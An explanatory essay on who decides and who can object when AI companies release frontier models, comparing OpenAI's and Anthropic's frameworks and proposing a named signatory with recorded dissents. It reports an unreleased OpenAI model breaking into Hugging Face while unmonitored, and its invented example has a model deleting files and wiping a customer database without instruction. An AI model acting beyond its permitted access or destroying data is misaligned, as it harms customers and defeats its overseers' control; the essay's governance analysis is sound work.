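# One accountable signatory and recorded dissents in decisions to release frontier AI models

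## How companies decide to release a frontier model today

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its day, such as those behind Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT. Before a company offers a new one to customers, its staff test whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into well-defended computer systems, and whether it might do serious damage with nobody directing it. They then add safeguards, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, monitoring how people use it, or limiting who gets access. Some risk always remains, and somebody at the company has to accept or refuse this residual risk. The release decision is the choice to make the model available outside the company, delay it, or withhold it.

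Under one proposal for deciding whether to release a frontier AI model, a single named official, the signatory, would make the decision and answer for it afterwards. Anyone with a formal part in the decision who disagreed could write a recorded dissent, which the company would keep, unaltered, with the decision. Drug regulators, courts, central banks and space agencies have long used accountable signatories or recorded dissents. Alternatives include letting each of several people stop a release, holding a vote, giving objectors confidential channels, or having someone outside the company decide. How much the proposal would change depends on what companies already do.

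Companies publish their rules in frontier safety frameworks, though they use various names for these documents. METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, proposed such documents in 2023, and the first company policy followed that September. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 sixteen companies promised to publish one, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve companies had done so: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, NVIDIA, Magic, Naver, G42 and Cohere. All twelve documents include some accountability measures, but only nine include conditions under which the company would halt a planned release.

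The people who appear in these documents hold quite different powers. To decide is to settle whether the model is released. To advise is to give the decider a recommendation, which the decider may reject. A veto is the power of one person or body to stop the release alone. Reviewing means examining the evidence or the process and reporting on it, before or after the decision. Objecting means telling the decider, or somebody above the decider, that the decision is wrong. Neither a review nor an objection stops a release unless someone with power acts on it. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes an example of reviewing. In November 2026, the company began letting four outside groups (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from inside the company. OpenAI's own leadership still decides whether to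 release a model.

### The stages of a release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a good guide to the stages because it covers them in order. It applies to every frontier model OpenAI plans to release, to agents that push the frontier of capability even if only OpenAI's staff will use them, and to changes that make an old assessment obsolete, such as publishing a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which let anyone with the hardware run it). The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, decides doubtful cases and has a role at almost every later stage.

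The evaluations come next. OpenAI tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing danger of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. It reaches Critical if it creates a danger with no ready precedent. In biology, a model that meaningfully helps a novice make a known threat reaches High, and one way to reach Critical is to enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat.

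Testers begin with automated tests. Each has a score, set in advance, that indicates the model may have reached a threshold. Testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses and give it the best tools available, because a determined attacker would try to get the same. Even then, OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. If the automated tests leave doubt, slower work follows, such as human experts trying to draw out dangerous behaviour or outside groups running laboratory studies.

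The results go to the SAG in a Capabilities Report. The SAG can then decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for more research. OpenAI describes the finding as a holistic judgment on all the evidence, including how far to trust the tests, so scores alone do not settle it. Well before anyone asks about release, people can disagree about what the model is able to do.

If the model needs safeguards, staff also write a Safeguards Report. It covers how severe harm could occur, the safeguards against each route to harm, the evidence that they work, the remaining risk, and any notable limits of the information. The SAG then recommends release, asks for more evidence, or finds the safeguards insufficient and proposes other conditions. OpenAI wants these recommendations to be as targeted and undisruptive as possible while still reducing the risk.

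The recommendation goes to "OpenAI Leadership", which in the framework means the chief executive or someone they designate. That person makes the go or no-go decision and accepts the residual risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) oversees these decisions and can demand reports, and the board may reverse the outcome. For major releases, OpenAI then publishes the scope of its tests, its evaluations in each tracked area and its reasons for going ahead, redacting where it thinks necessary.

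Anthropic follows a different schedule, centred on a Risk Report that it publishes every three to six months under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July. The report covers all released models together, plus some that only staff use. Experts inside the company assess the risks and draft the report. Other staff, and usually trusted outsiders, then comment on any weak methods or gaps in the evidence. The report and the comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), who is responsible for carrying out the policy. They make what Anthropic calls the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any release plans that follow from it. They then send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body with no financial stake in the company that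 helps choose and advise its board.

Individual launches do not follow this calendar. Anthropic releases each new model with a system card, which describes the model's testing and behaviour, and promises a separate risk analysis if the model is significantly more capable than those covered by its published analyses. The RSO is also responsible for approving release decisions based on the risk assessments. But the policy provides for collecting internal comments and sending them to the board and the LTBT only as part of the periodic Risk Report, with no equivalent for a model released between reports. Anthropic has not promised a signed document for each launch with the objections attached.

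The two companies also ask the decider different questions. OpenAI's test is whether the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. Anthropic's Risk Report has to explain whether the benefits of the models justify the risk that remains after safeguards. Both tests leave a great deal to judgment, including how much risk reduction is sufficient, but Anthropic's leaves more because two people who agree on every measurement can still disagree about how much good a model will do.

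### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because the document no longer fitted the systems it was building (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). A replacement does not appear to be public yet. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used the existing framework to place the Astra model at the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the first model OpenAI had put there. The 2025 framework gives little guidance for a model at that level. It requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI wrote at the time that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that threshold.

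Accounts also differ on who does the groundwork for release decisions. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

Release decisions come too late to prevent some harms, including one that helped cause the rewrite. While OpenAI was testing an unreleased model, and before anyone had decided whether to release it, the model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers. Constantin reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated it. OpenAI has since moved some of its controls earlier. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued for written safety documentation before frontier reinforcement learning runs continue. Its *Managing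 frontier AI risk*, from November, sets out separate safeguards for research, staff use and outside release, with a review before a model moves from one stage to the next. A signatory who first sees a model at the last of those reviews takes on any problems that earlier reviewers let through.

### Who decides, and who can stop it

Side by side, the two companies' rules look like this.

| | Anthropic (version 3.4) | OpenAI (version 2) |
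| --- | --- | --- |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the RSO, together | The chief executive, or a person the chief executive designates |
| Who can stop or reverse it | The board and the LTBT, whose approval is necessary when marginal risk plays a major role | The board, which may reverse the decision or order a different course |
| What the company writes down | Risk Report and internal comments on it | Reports to the SAG, and the SAG's decision and reasoning |
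| Who sees that record | Chief executive, RSO, board and LTBT see the report and the comments; staff see the report | Leadership gets the SAG's reasoning; the board can demand reports; employees can ask for a summary |

OpenAI comes closer to a single signatory, since one person decides and accepts the risk. But that person is hard to identify from outside, because the framework assigns the power to an office and lets its holder designate someone else. It doesn't require the company to publish, or even record internally, who made the decision on a particular model.

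Anthropic's policy gives the decision to two people, the chief executive and the RSO, but has no rule for when they disagree. The natural reading is that both must agree, which would give each a veto. The policy doesn't cover how the RSO is appointed or removed. If the chief executive can replace the RSO at will, the RSO's veto is a weaker check than it appears.

The SAG at OpenAI has no veto. Leadership can decide without the group's participation, so the group cannot, in OpenAI's word, "filibuster". This rule sensibly prevents the group from gaining an unintended veto by holding up a release until it finishes its advice. The appointments are harder to defend, because leadership picks the SAG's members and chair and may renew the members' one-year terms. An adviser who hopes for another year has a reason to stay on good terms with the person who receives the advice.

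OpenAI's board can reverse a release decision after the fact, but how much that helps depends on the kind of release. If customers use the model through OpenAI's own servers, the company can switch it off. Once thousands of people have downloaded a model's weights, nobody can recall them. The power to reverse an open release is therefore close to worthless unless the board uses it before launch, and the framework only gives the SSC visibility into the process, without requiring anyone to wait for the committee.

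At Anthropic, the board and the LTBT ordinarily learn of a decision after the chief executive and the RSO have made it. But both bodies must explicitly approve the Risk Report when an argument about marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to proceed. This is the argument that a company's own model adds little danger because other companies' models already pose the same danger. It can be correct, but every company in a race can make it at the same time, so all of them can go ahead while the total risk rises. Nobody in particular is assigned to judge whether the argument's role was "major". In practice the question will reach the chief executive and the RSO first, and they give up their sole control of the decision if they answer yes.

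OpenAI addresses the same argument by setting conditions rather than requiring extra signatures. If another developer releases a model of comparable danger without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. To do so, it must judge that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and stay more protective than the other developer. The public acknowledgement constrains the company even if the board is not paying attention. But whoever wants to know whether the model can be released also judges whether the conditions hold.

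The companies also differ in who can change their release rules. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the RSO propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the LTBT. Anthropic issued five versions of its rules between February and July 2026. Some of the changes strengthened outside checks. According to Anthropic (2026), the 29 April version gave the LTBT power to request an external review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. At OpenAI, the SAG recommends changes and leadership decides, as with releases. The person who makes OpenAI's release decisions can therefore also change the rules for making them, unless the board intervenes.

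Governments can also limit a release, even without a role in the company's own procedure. Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that in June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of its GPT-5.6 model, with access approved customer by customer.

### The other developers

The rest of the industry's published rules are clearer about when a decision must be made than about who makes it. METR has collected passages that show what triggers a decision. Google DeepMind defines "Critical Capability Levels", at which a model without mitigations may pose a heightened risk of severe harm, with sets for misuse, machine learning research and misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend). Meta commits to stop development if a model reaches its critical threshold and the company cannot mitigate the risk. Microsoft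 rates each tracked capability as low, medium, high or critical, and uses the rating to inform decisions about safeguards and deployment. Amazon's development team applies safeguards once evaluations show that a model has crossed a threshold. xAI, which relies more on numerical benchmarks than most, describes thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize".

These commitments differ a lot in strength. Meta firmly commits to stopping if its condition is met, while xAI's wording commits it to very little. All of them need somebody to declare that the condition has been met, because it takes judgment to decide whether a model has reached a threshold written in words, like "meaningful uplift" to an attacker's ability.

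In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined all twelve frameworks and found it unclear who makes the final decision or holds a veto. Their study is the most detailed comparison of the frameworks so far. The researchers work at SaferAI, which had already rated AI companies' risk management. They drew 65 criteria from established practice in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance, weighted them, and scored each company on each one. They published a quotation, a reason and a suggested improvement for each of the 780 scores.

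The median framework scored 18%. Anthropic had the highest total, at 34%, and Cohere the lowest, at 8%. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

The widest gap was in risk governance, which covers who makes decisions, who challenges them and who checks. The median score was 20%, while the best practice in the group came to 75%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that one reason for the gap is that governance can borrow from other industries, whereas methods for analysing the risks of frontier AI are still under development. The median was zero on the criterion of having an executive officer in charge of risk. Anthropic scored 75% on that criterion, and Microsoft, G42 and Cohere each got 25% for mentioning a related role without describing it in detail. Seven of the twelve companies scored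 zero on internal audit.

The absolute scores deserve little weight. The criteria come from earlier work that shares an author with the study, and they hold a young industry to the standards of industries with decades of practice. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that scoring involves subjective judgment and that written commitments may not match what companies do. Anthropic has also rewritten its policy since. The comparison between companies is more reliable because the study scored all twelve on the same criteria, and it shows that at least one competitor has already put most of the missing governance rules in writing.

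### What the law adds

California's SB 53 and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI give these documents some legal force. Under the passage of SB 53 that METR quotes, a large frontier developer must write, publish and comply with a framework that covers, among other things, how it sets thresholds for catastrophic risk. A developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what counts as a violation. In Europe, a developer can show that it complies with the AI Act by signing the Code, which requires it to give the EU's AI Office a framework. Being bound by their own frameworks gives companies some reason to keep their commitments vague.

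In May 2026, OpenAI wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet both sets of rules. When announcing it, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach. The new framework covers smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework does, including single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Its section on responsibility names no individual or executive post. It assigns compliance in California to OpenAI OpCo LLC and compliance with the Code to OpenAI Ireland Limited, whose board oversees systemic risk for EU purposes. For the details of release decisions, it refers to the Preparedness Framework, under which the chief executive or a designee decides.

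The same document does require OpenAI to record why it considers a model's risks acceptable, including the foreseeable conditions under which that justification might fail. Supporters of a signatory would welcome this duty, since someone could check the record against events years later. But the record is an argument for release, and nothing obliges its writers to include the arguments against.

### Whose disagreement goes on file

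Neither Anthropic's policy nor OpenAI's two frameworks require the company to record an individual's dissent from a release decision, though both companies have rules that come close to requiring this.

Anthropic comes closer. Internal comments on a Risk Report go to the two deciders and then to the board and the LTBT, so criticism can reach people beyond the chief executive. But the policy does not specify whether the comments are passed on verbatim or summarized, whether they include names, or whether anyone must respond to them. Staff also comment on the draft report rather than the release decision, so someone who thinks the report is accurate but the release is a mistake has no obvious place to record that objection.

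OpenAI's rules do not require anyone to tell the chief executive when members of the SAG disagree. The company documents the group's decision and reasoning, and the chair makes any final decision the group needs. If four members think the safeguards are too weak and the chair disagrees, the chair can recommend release, and OpenAI meets its duty by documenting that recommendation and the reasoning behind it. The chief executive might still hear about the four members' objections, and a conscientious chair would make sure of it.

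Both companies also let employees report suspected breaches. Anthropic accepts anonymous reports, documents each report and its findings, updates the board every quarter and promises to protect reporters from retaliation. If a report concerns the RSO, at least one board member receives it. OpenAI employees can also raise concerns about how the company implements its framework. These channels are mainly for reporting broken rules, rather than for objecting to a release that follows the rules but is still a bad idea.

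Until July 2026, all Anthropic staff with regular clearance were to receive the unredacted Risk Report. Version 3.4 guarantees it to at least 200 employees and gives the rest a version with minimal redactions because, the company explains, some of the information is both relevant to risk and highly sensitive. The guarantee does not extend to the internal comments.

External reviewers are the only people Anthropic commits to asking for written, public disagreement. In a full external review, the reviewers state whether and why they dispute any of the report's key claims, and Anthropic asks them to publish. Anthropic must commission such a review when a report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits information important to judging the risk. The LTBT can also request a review, public or private. Reviewers receive the report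 within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment, so their objections can arrive after the chief executive and the RSO have decided.

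## The case for one named signatory with objections on file

The proposal would require the person deciding on a release to read and answer objections before the model goes out. It has six rules.

1. One named person, the signatory, decides whether to release the model. The signatory can refuse, cannot pass the decision to a deputy, and must sign before anyone below the board can launch.
2. The company fixes a list of people entitled to object before testing begins. It would normally include the heads of the teams that tested the model and built its safeguards.
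3. Before the signatory signs, each person on the list writes either a dissent or a statement of no objection. Silence does not count as agreement.
4. The signatory replies to every dissent in writing.
5. Dissents and replies go into storage that the signatory cannot edit.
6. The whole file goes to the board automatically at the moment of signing, so nobody gets to judge whether the board needs to see it.

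The people on the list cannot veto a release, but they can require the signatory to answer their objections, and the board will receive both the objections and the answers. NASA did something similar in 2006, when its administrator launched a space shuttle over the written objections of the agency's chief engineer and its head of safety.

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest published proposal for AI. It proposes that each consequential decision at an AI company leave a record of who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, who decided, whether anyone could still stop or undo it, and what happened afterwards. The record would name any decider who overrides a warning. The paper insists that challenges come before the decision, because a company that logs them later can prove only that it heard dissent, not that dissent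 could have changed anything. Three of the four authors work on tools for this kind of decision review, so they have an interest in its adoption.

Their version goes further than the six rules by covering earlier choices, such as which evaluations to run and which incidents to class as minor, because a release is the last of perhaps hundreds of decisions. Only a record that wide would have covered the model that broke into Hugging Face during testing. An outside supervisor would also keep the challengers' names, so that a junior employee could object safely, and the public would see a summary. The six rules keep names in the file because a signatory can question a person more usefully than an anonymous note. A company whose staff expect retaliation should probably have the outside supervisor keep the names instead.

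### Why one person

Alexander Hamilton, in *The Federalist 70* (1788), defended the single president in the proposed US Constitution against people who wanted an executive council. Part of his argument was that one person can act faster, more decisively and more secretly than a group. This advantage matters little here, because a model release that can wait a month is more like passing a law than fighting a battle. Hamilton himself thought that quick decisions in a legislature did more harm than good, because disagreement there makes people deliberate.

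Hamilton's argument about blame applies better to model releases. He wrote that plurality "tends to conceal faults, and destroy responsibility". When several people share a decision that goes badly, each can accuse the others, and outsiders cannot tell who caused it. Someone who decides with a council can always claim that it overruled him, and few people will take the trouble to check. Hamilton's example was New York, whose governor shared the power of appointment with a council. After some scandalous appointments, the governor blamed the council and the council blamed his nominations. Hamilton left out the details "in tenderness to individuals", so his readers had to take the story on trust.

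He also thought public censure mattered more than legal punishment, because officials lose the public's confidence far more often than they commit crimes. The same is likely to be true of AI releases. A company can follow all its rules and still release a model it should have held back. The public can criticise that judgment even when there is nothing to prosecute, but the criticism needs to be directed at a particular person.

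Dennis Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, named this difficulty the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a decision, in so many ways, that it is hard even in principle to say who is responsible for the result. Frontier releases also involve many people. One team evaluates the model, another builds the safeguards, a committee makes a recommendation, and an executive approves the release. Sometimes even the approving executive is hard to identify. Microsoft's framework, as Stelling and colleagues quote it, leaves the final decision to "Executive Officers (or their delegates)", which specifies only a rank and allows the officers to delegate the decision.

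Thompson only partly supports having a single signatory. He rejects collective responsibility, in which everyone or no one is blamed regardless of what they did, but he also rejects hierarchical responsibility, in which whoever is at the top is blamed. He wants individuals to answer for what they themselves caused, provided they acted knowingly and freely. On that view, the signatory should answer for releasing the model, and the head of biological testing should answer for the biological tests. This is a good reason to collect signed statements from all reviewers, whether or not they object.

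### Why the objections belong in the same file

Hamilton distrusted advisers almost as much as joint decision-makers. He wrote that a council advising a magistrate who is responsible for his own decisions was nearly always "a cloak to his faults". If he was right, a thick file of advice could make a signatory less accountable.

James Iredell, a delegate to North Carolina's ratifying convention, offered an answer that July in a speech recorded in ConSource's *North Carolina Ratification Convention Debates*. The Constitution had no executive council, but it let the president require written opinions from the heads of departments. Iredell argued that putting advice in writing would make these advisers more cautious and leave them answerable for plainly bad advice. Otherwise, they might collude with the president or tell him what he wanted to hear. The president could not use their advice as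 an excuse, because he would be free to reject it. But a president bound by a council could say that its members were men of integrity and that he could not have acted against them.

Iredell's and Hamilton's views conflict less than they seem to. A council that gives a single opinion makes it easier for the signatory to shift blame, and OpenAI's SAG carries some of that risk because it makes a single recommendation. Five separate opinions, two of them opposed, make blame much harder to shift. But Iredell's president consulted his officers only when he chose to. The people on the proposed list write their opinions whether or not the signatory asks, which matters because a signatory who has already decided to release has little reason to ask.

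Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, examines the excuses that officials give after a disaster, and a dissent on file weakens the main ones. One is ignorance, which Thompson accepts only when it was neither deliberate nor negligent. An inquiry may have to argue at length about what a competent executive should have expected, but a signatory who has replied to a dated warning clearly knew about the hazard. Another excuse is that the official had no choice. Thompson thinks this usually means that the choices were unpleasant, and that an inquiry should ask which alternatives were realistically open. A dissent that requests a six-week delay records one such alternative.

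Officials also say that someone else would have done it if they had not. Thompson replies that if this excuses one person, it excuses each of the others, and then nobody is responsible. The marginal-risk argument resembles this excuse. Even when it is true that a release will add little harm, the person who releases the model still has to defend that decision.

A named signatory and recorded dissents are each weak alone. If dissenters write to a committee, each member may expect another to deal with the problem. A signatory with no dissents on file can say, perhaps truthfully, that nobody gave a warning. With both in place, an inquiry can establish who approved the release and when, what specific hazard they had been warned about, and why they went ahead.

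### One release, from evidence to outcome

In an invented example, a company called Halden wants to offer a model called Tern to customers through its own servers on 1 March. Tern can work unattended for days inside a customer's computer systems. Halden's chief executive is the signatory, and the list has five people: the heads of biological testing, cybersecurity testing, alignment, safeguards and customer operations. They receive the evidence on 15 February and have a week to respond.

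The heads of biological testing, safeguards and customer operations write that they have no objection, and each signs the part of the evidence their team produced.

The head of cybersecurity testing dissents because Tern did well at breaking into poorly maintained office networks and Halden has too few staff to investigate suspicious accounts. The dissent records a 35% probability that, within 90 days of release, criminals will use Tern to break into an outside organisation and cause losses above $1 million, as confirmed by the police or Halden's own logs. The head of testing asks Halden to limit Tern's security tools to customers whose identity the company has checked.

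The head of alignment dissents for a different reason. In three of 400 long trials, Tern deleted files nobody had told it to touch. The head of alignment estimates a 40% probability that within 90 days Tern will destroy a customer's data without instruction, costing that customer more than $100,000, and wants Halden to hold back the unattended mode for six weeks and run more trials.

On 26 February the signatory replies to both. On break-ins, the signatory accepts the identity checks. The head of cybersecurity testing then lowers the forecast to 20% but keeps the objection, because criminals can use other people's identities. The signatory estimates 5%, and adds that the release would be worth making even at 20%, since defenders will use the same tools to repair their networks. On data loss, the signatory refuses the delay. The signatory estimates 10%, because the trials ran without the backups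 that most customers keep, but concedes that the release would not be justified at 40%.

The two replies record different kinds of disagreement. The two sides disagree about how much risk of break-ins is acceptable, and no later event can settle that. On data loss, they agree about what would be acceptable but disagree about the facts, so the next 90 days will provide some evidence.

The file also sets conditions for withdrawal. Halden will suspend the security tools after one confirmed break-in of the kind described. It will switch off the unattended mode within 24 hours if any customer suffers a data loss above the threshold, or if ten customers in one week report deletions they did not request. The head of customer operations can take either step without permission, but turning either feature back on requires a new signed record. If Halden were publishing Tern's weights, this part of the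 file would have to state that withdrawal was impossible, and the signatory would have to justify a release that could not be reversed.

The signatory signs on 28 February and the board receives everything that day. On day 51, Tern wipes the accounts database of a freight company whose backups had stopped working without anyone noticing. The loss is $240,000, and customer operations switches off the unattended mode that evening. By day 90, nobody has confirmed a break-in. The board's secretary and an outside auditor, neither of whom reports to the signatory, record the two outcomes.

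The board can now ask whether anyone checked how many customers had working backups before the signatory relied on them. If someone surveyed 200 customers and found that 190 had working backups, the signatory made a reasonable judgment that turned out badly. If the signatory only assumed that customers had them, the board has found a fault it can correct before the next release.

### Scoring the forecasts

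Because the forecasts are numbers, the board can also score them. A Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

| Harm within 90 days | Dissenter's forecast | Signatory's forecast | Did it happen? | Dissenter's score | Signatory's score |
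| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Break-in above $1 million | 20% | 5% | No | 0.04 | 0.0025 |
| Data loss above $100,000 | 40% | 10% | Yes | 0.36 | 0.81 |

The two dissenters average 0.20 and the signatory about 0.41, so the dissenters look like better forecasters. But that ranking depends on the freight company's faulty backups. If they had worked, the dissenters would have averaged 0.10 and the signatory less than 0.01.

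The score does reward honesty over the long run. If the real chance of an event is *q*, a forecaster who says *p* can expect a score of (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The forecaster cannot control the second term, and the first is smallest when *p* equals *q*. A reviewer who inflates a 20% risk to 60% to get attention will, on average, score worse than one who reports 20%.

However, it can take many releases for the better forecaster to pull ahead. Suppose the chance of a serious break-in is 20% at every release, so the head of cybersecurity testing is exactly right and the signatory, at 5%, is much too low. After one release, the signatory still has the better score 80% of the time, because there is usually no break-in. If the releases are independent, the head of cybersecurity testing is ahead 79% of the time after 20 releases and about 97% of the time after 100. A company with five major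 releases a year would need four years to reach 20. Asking several questions about each release would help, but less than it might seem, since one mistaken belief about a model can distort all the forecasts about it.

The method is nearly useless for catastrophes. If a catastrophe's true chance is one in 1,000 and it doesn't happen, the scores of a forecaster who gave that figure and one who said zero differ by one millionth of a point. Halden can learn who predicts data losses well, but has to guess whether the same person predicts biological weapons risks well.

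The scores also leave out the dissents that worked. If a signatory refuses a release, nobody learns whether the harm would have happened. An added safeguard may prevent the harm, which makes the dissenter look like an alarmist. Asking for a second forecast after the signatory's reply, as Halden did, solves the problem for added safeguards but not for refused releases. The board should therefore also count how many decisions changed after a challenge, which Rosenbacke and colleagues consider the most informative number about control. Halden's identity checks would count as one such change.

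### A signatory without power

Suppose instead that Halden had made a safety officer sign. The chief executive sets the launch date, announces it to investors and gives the officer half the testers the job needs. The officer can, in theory, refuse to sign. After a disaster, Halden gives the public the officer's name, and the file doesn't mention the people who set the date and the budget.

US aviation law deals with this by tying responsibility to control. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Safety Management Systems* (2015) requires an airline to identify an accountable executive who has final authority over its operations, controls the money and the staff, and keeps ultimate responsibility for safety performance. Since 2024 the rule has also covered companies that design and build aircraft. Airline trade groups had told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that the safety manager was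 better suited to be responsible for putting the safety management system in place, but the FAA kept the requirement for "a single, identifiable person" with final authority so that top management would have to involve itself in safety. It also required safety staff to be independent enough to report directly to that person.

An airline's accountable executive answers for its whole safety system but does not approve each flight, and the airline separately identifies which levels of management may accept safety risks. Aviation law therefore strongly supports giving the signatory control of money and staff, but it offers weaker support for having a top executive approve every release. Frontier releases are far rarer than flights, so it is practical for a senior person to decide on each one.

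Even when the signatory has real power, the signature can protect everyone else from blame. Thompson argues in *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014) that when a leader "takes responsibility", the leader usually suffers little and the search for other responsible people often stops. He is equally critical of inquiries that name nobody. The commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 chose not to assign individual blame and explained the disaster partly as a "failure of imagination", which gave reformers no way to tell which offices to redesign. Thompson would trace individual actions as far as the evidence allows, separate them from faults in the organisation, and then make named overseers responsible for correcting those faults. In Halden's case, an inquiry should begin with the signatory's reply about backups and go on to whoever designed the trials and set the launch date.

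It is harder to decide how harshly to treat a signatory afterwards. If the record can have no consequences for the signatory, the name on it is "decoration", as Rosenbacke and colleagues put it. But if the consequences are too harsh, the signatory will choose whatever is easiest to defend, like a surgeon who keeps a low death rate by turning away the sickest patients. For an AI company that would mean false blocks, in which it stops models that were safe. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose reviewing how the signatory decided, including whether the signatory disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty, answered the warning and left the critic alone. They admit that this only partly solves the problem. It is still the right standard, because a signatory who accepts a 10% risk on good evidence will sometimes be unlucky.

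### Who should sign

If the signatory needs control of money, staff and the launch date, the chief executive is the obvious choice, but also has the most to gain from approving a release. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, so investors can now react to a delayed model within minutes. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information that Anthropic made computing deals worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Anyone who has to find that money is a poor judge of whether a model's residual risk is acceptable.

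Having someone else sign would not remove this interest. The chief executive would still set budgets and deadlines and influence careers, but less of this would be visible in the file. A chief executive who signs at least has to defend the release personally against the best objections the staff can write. Signing does not make the judgment impartial, so the design relies on the board to read the file and act on it.

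Boards differ in whether they can act on recorded dissents. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Anthropic's founders keep 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, but that the Long-Term Benefit Trust can appoint a majority of the directors. Dissents would therefore reach some directors the founders did not choose. OpenAI's history is less encouraging. Its board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023. He returned four days later after a revolt by employees and pressure from investors, and most of the directors who had removed him then left.

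A safety officer would know the evidence better than the chief executive and might feel less commercial pressure, although an officer who owns company shares feels some. But an officer whom the chief executive can dismiss is the scapegoat described above. If only the board can dismiss the officer, and nobody can launch without the officer's signature, the officer has a veto over the chief executive, which is a different design with its own rationale. The company would also lose its best-placed critic, because an officer who has signed a release has to defend it.

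Anthropic has proposed legal standards under which each company would identify a "primarily responsible corporate officer" for implementing and complying with its safety framework. A safety officer could reasonably hold that job without signing releases, because whether the company followed its procedure is a separate question from whether it should release the model.

A non-executive director is harder for the chief executive to punish, but works part-time and sees mostly what management shows them. According to Thompson, overseers in general face a dilemma because they need inside knowledge but get much of it from friendships and long experience within the organisation, which make them less independent. If a director signed, the rest of the board would also have to review a colleague's decision, which weakens the only check above the signatory.

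If a company's board can overrule its chief executive in practice, it is best for the chief executive to sign and for the safety officer to be first on the list of people entitled to object. If the chief executive controls the board, nobody inside the company can correct a self-interested decision to sign, and the case for having someone outside the company decide becomes much stronger.

Even with a strong board, the chief executive usually decides who runs the testing teams. Rosenbacke and colleagues want challenges to come from people whose pay and promotion do not depend on the release going ahead. Few employees of an AI company fit that description, since most hope its models succeed. The board can at least require its own approval before anyone dismisses, demotes or reassigns a person on the list, and keep that protection for a year or two after a dissent.

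## The case for several vetoes or a vote

Protecting objectors gives them no power over the release. Under the six rules, a signatory can read five well-argued dissents, answer each one and still release the model. Supporters of shared control think that no one person should be able to release a dangerous model, even if the company carefully records the objections.

A company can share control over a release by giving each of several reviewers a veto, so that all of them have to approve it, or by holding a vote, so that only a majority has to. Vetoes and votes fail in different ways.

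### OpenAI's vetoes over training

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI's guidelines of 28 September 2026 apply the idea before deployment, during frontier reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and the company strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. OpenAI would like its written arguments for continuing a run to meet this standard, but calls that an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges how hard it is to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* that one former employee, David Robinson, wants AI developers to operate the way nuclear plants do. Robinson, who had been in charge of transparency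 for the safety team, resigned and made the argument in an article for *The Atlantic*.

According to Bu Shuqing (卜淑情) in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report in the Chinese financial press, the safety case covers how the company trains the model to behave, contains it and monitors it. A colleague then writes a dissent report, looking for holes in the argument and estimating the risk separately, and the training team has to respond. Next, the case goes to several senior leaders, including a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. The senior leader in charge of the run answers for the safety case and for the handling of any incident, and this counts in performance reviews. The board's Safety and Security Committee can see the case, and auditors get enough access to check it. IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), from a Chinese technology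 news site, lists the same three roles and individual vetoes, and reports that OpenAI had started using the guidelines.

These vetoes apply to training, not release. A veto over training can prevent a dangerous model from existing, which no release decision can do. But a model can finish training without incident and still be unsafe to release, for instance because customers could use it to break into networks. The decision to release it still falls under the Preparedness Framework.

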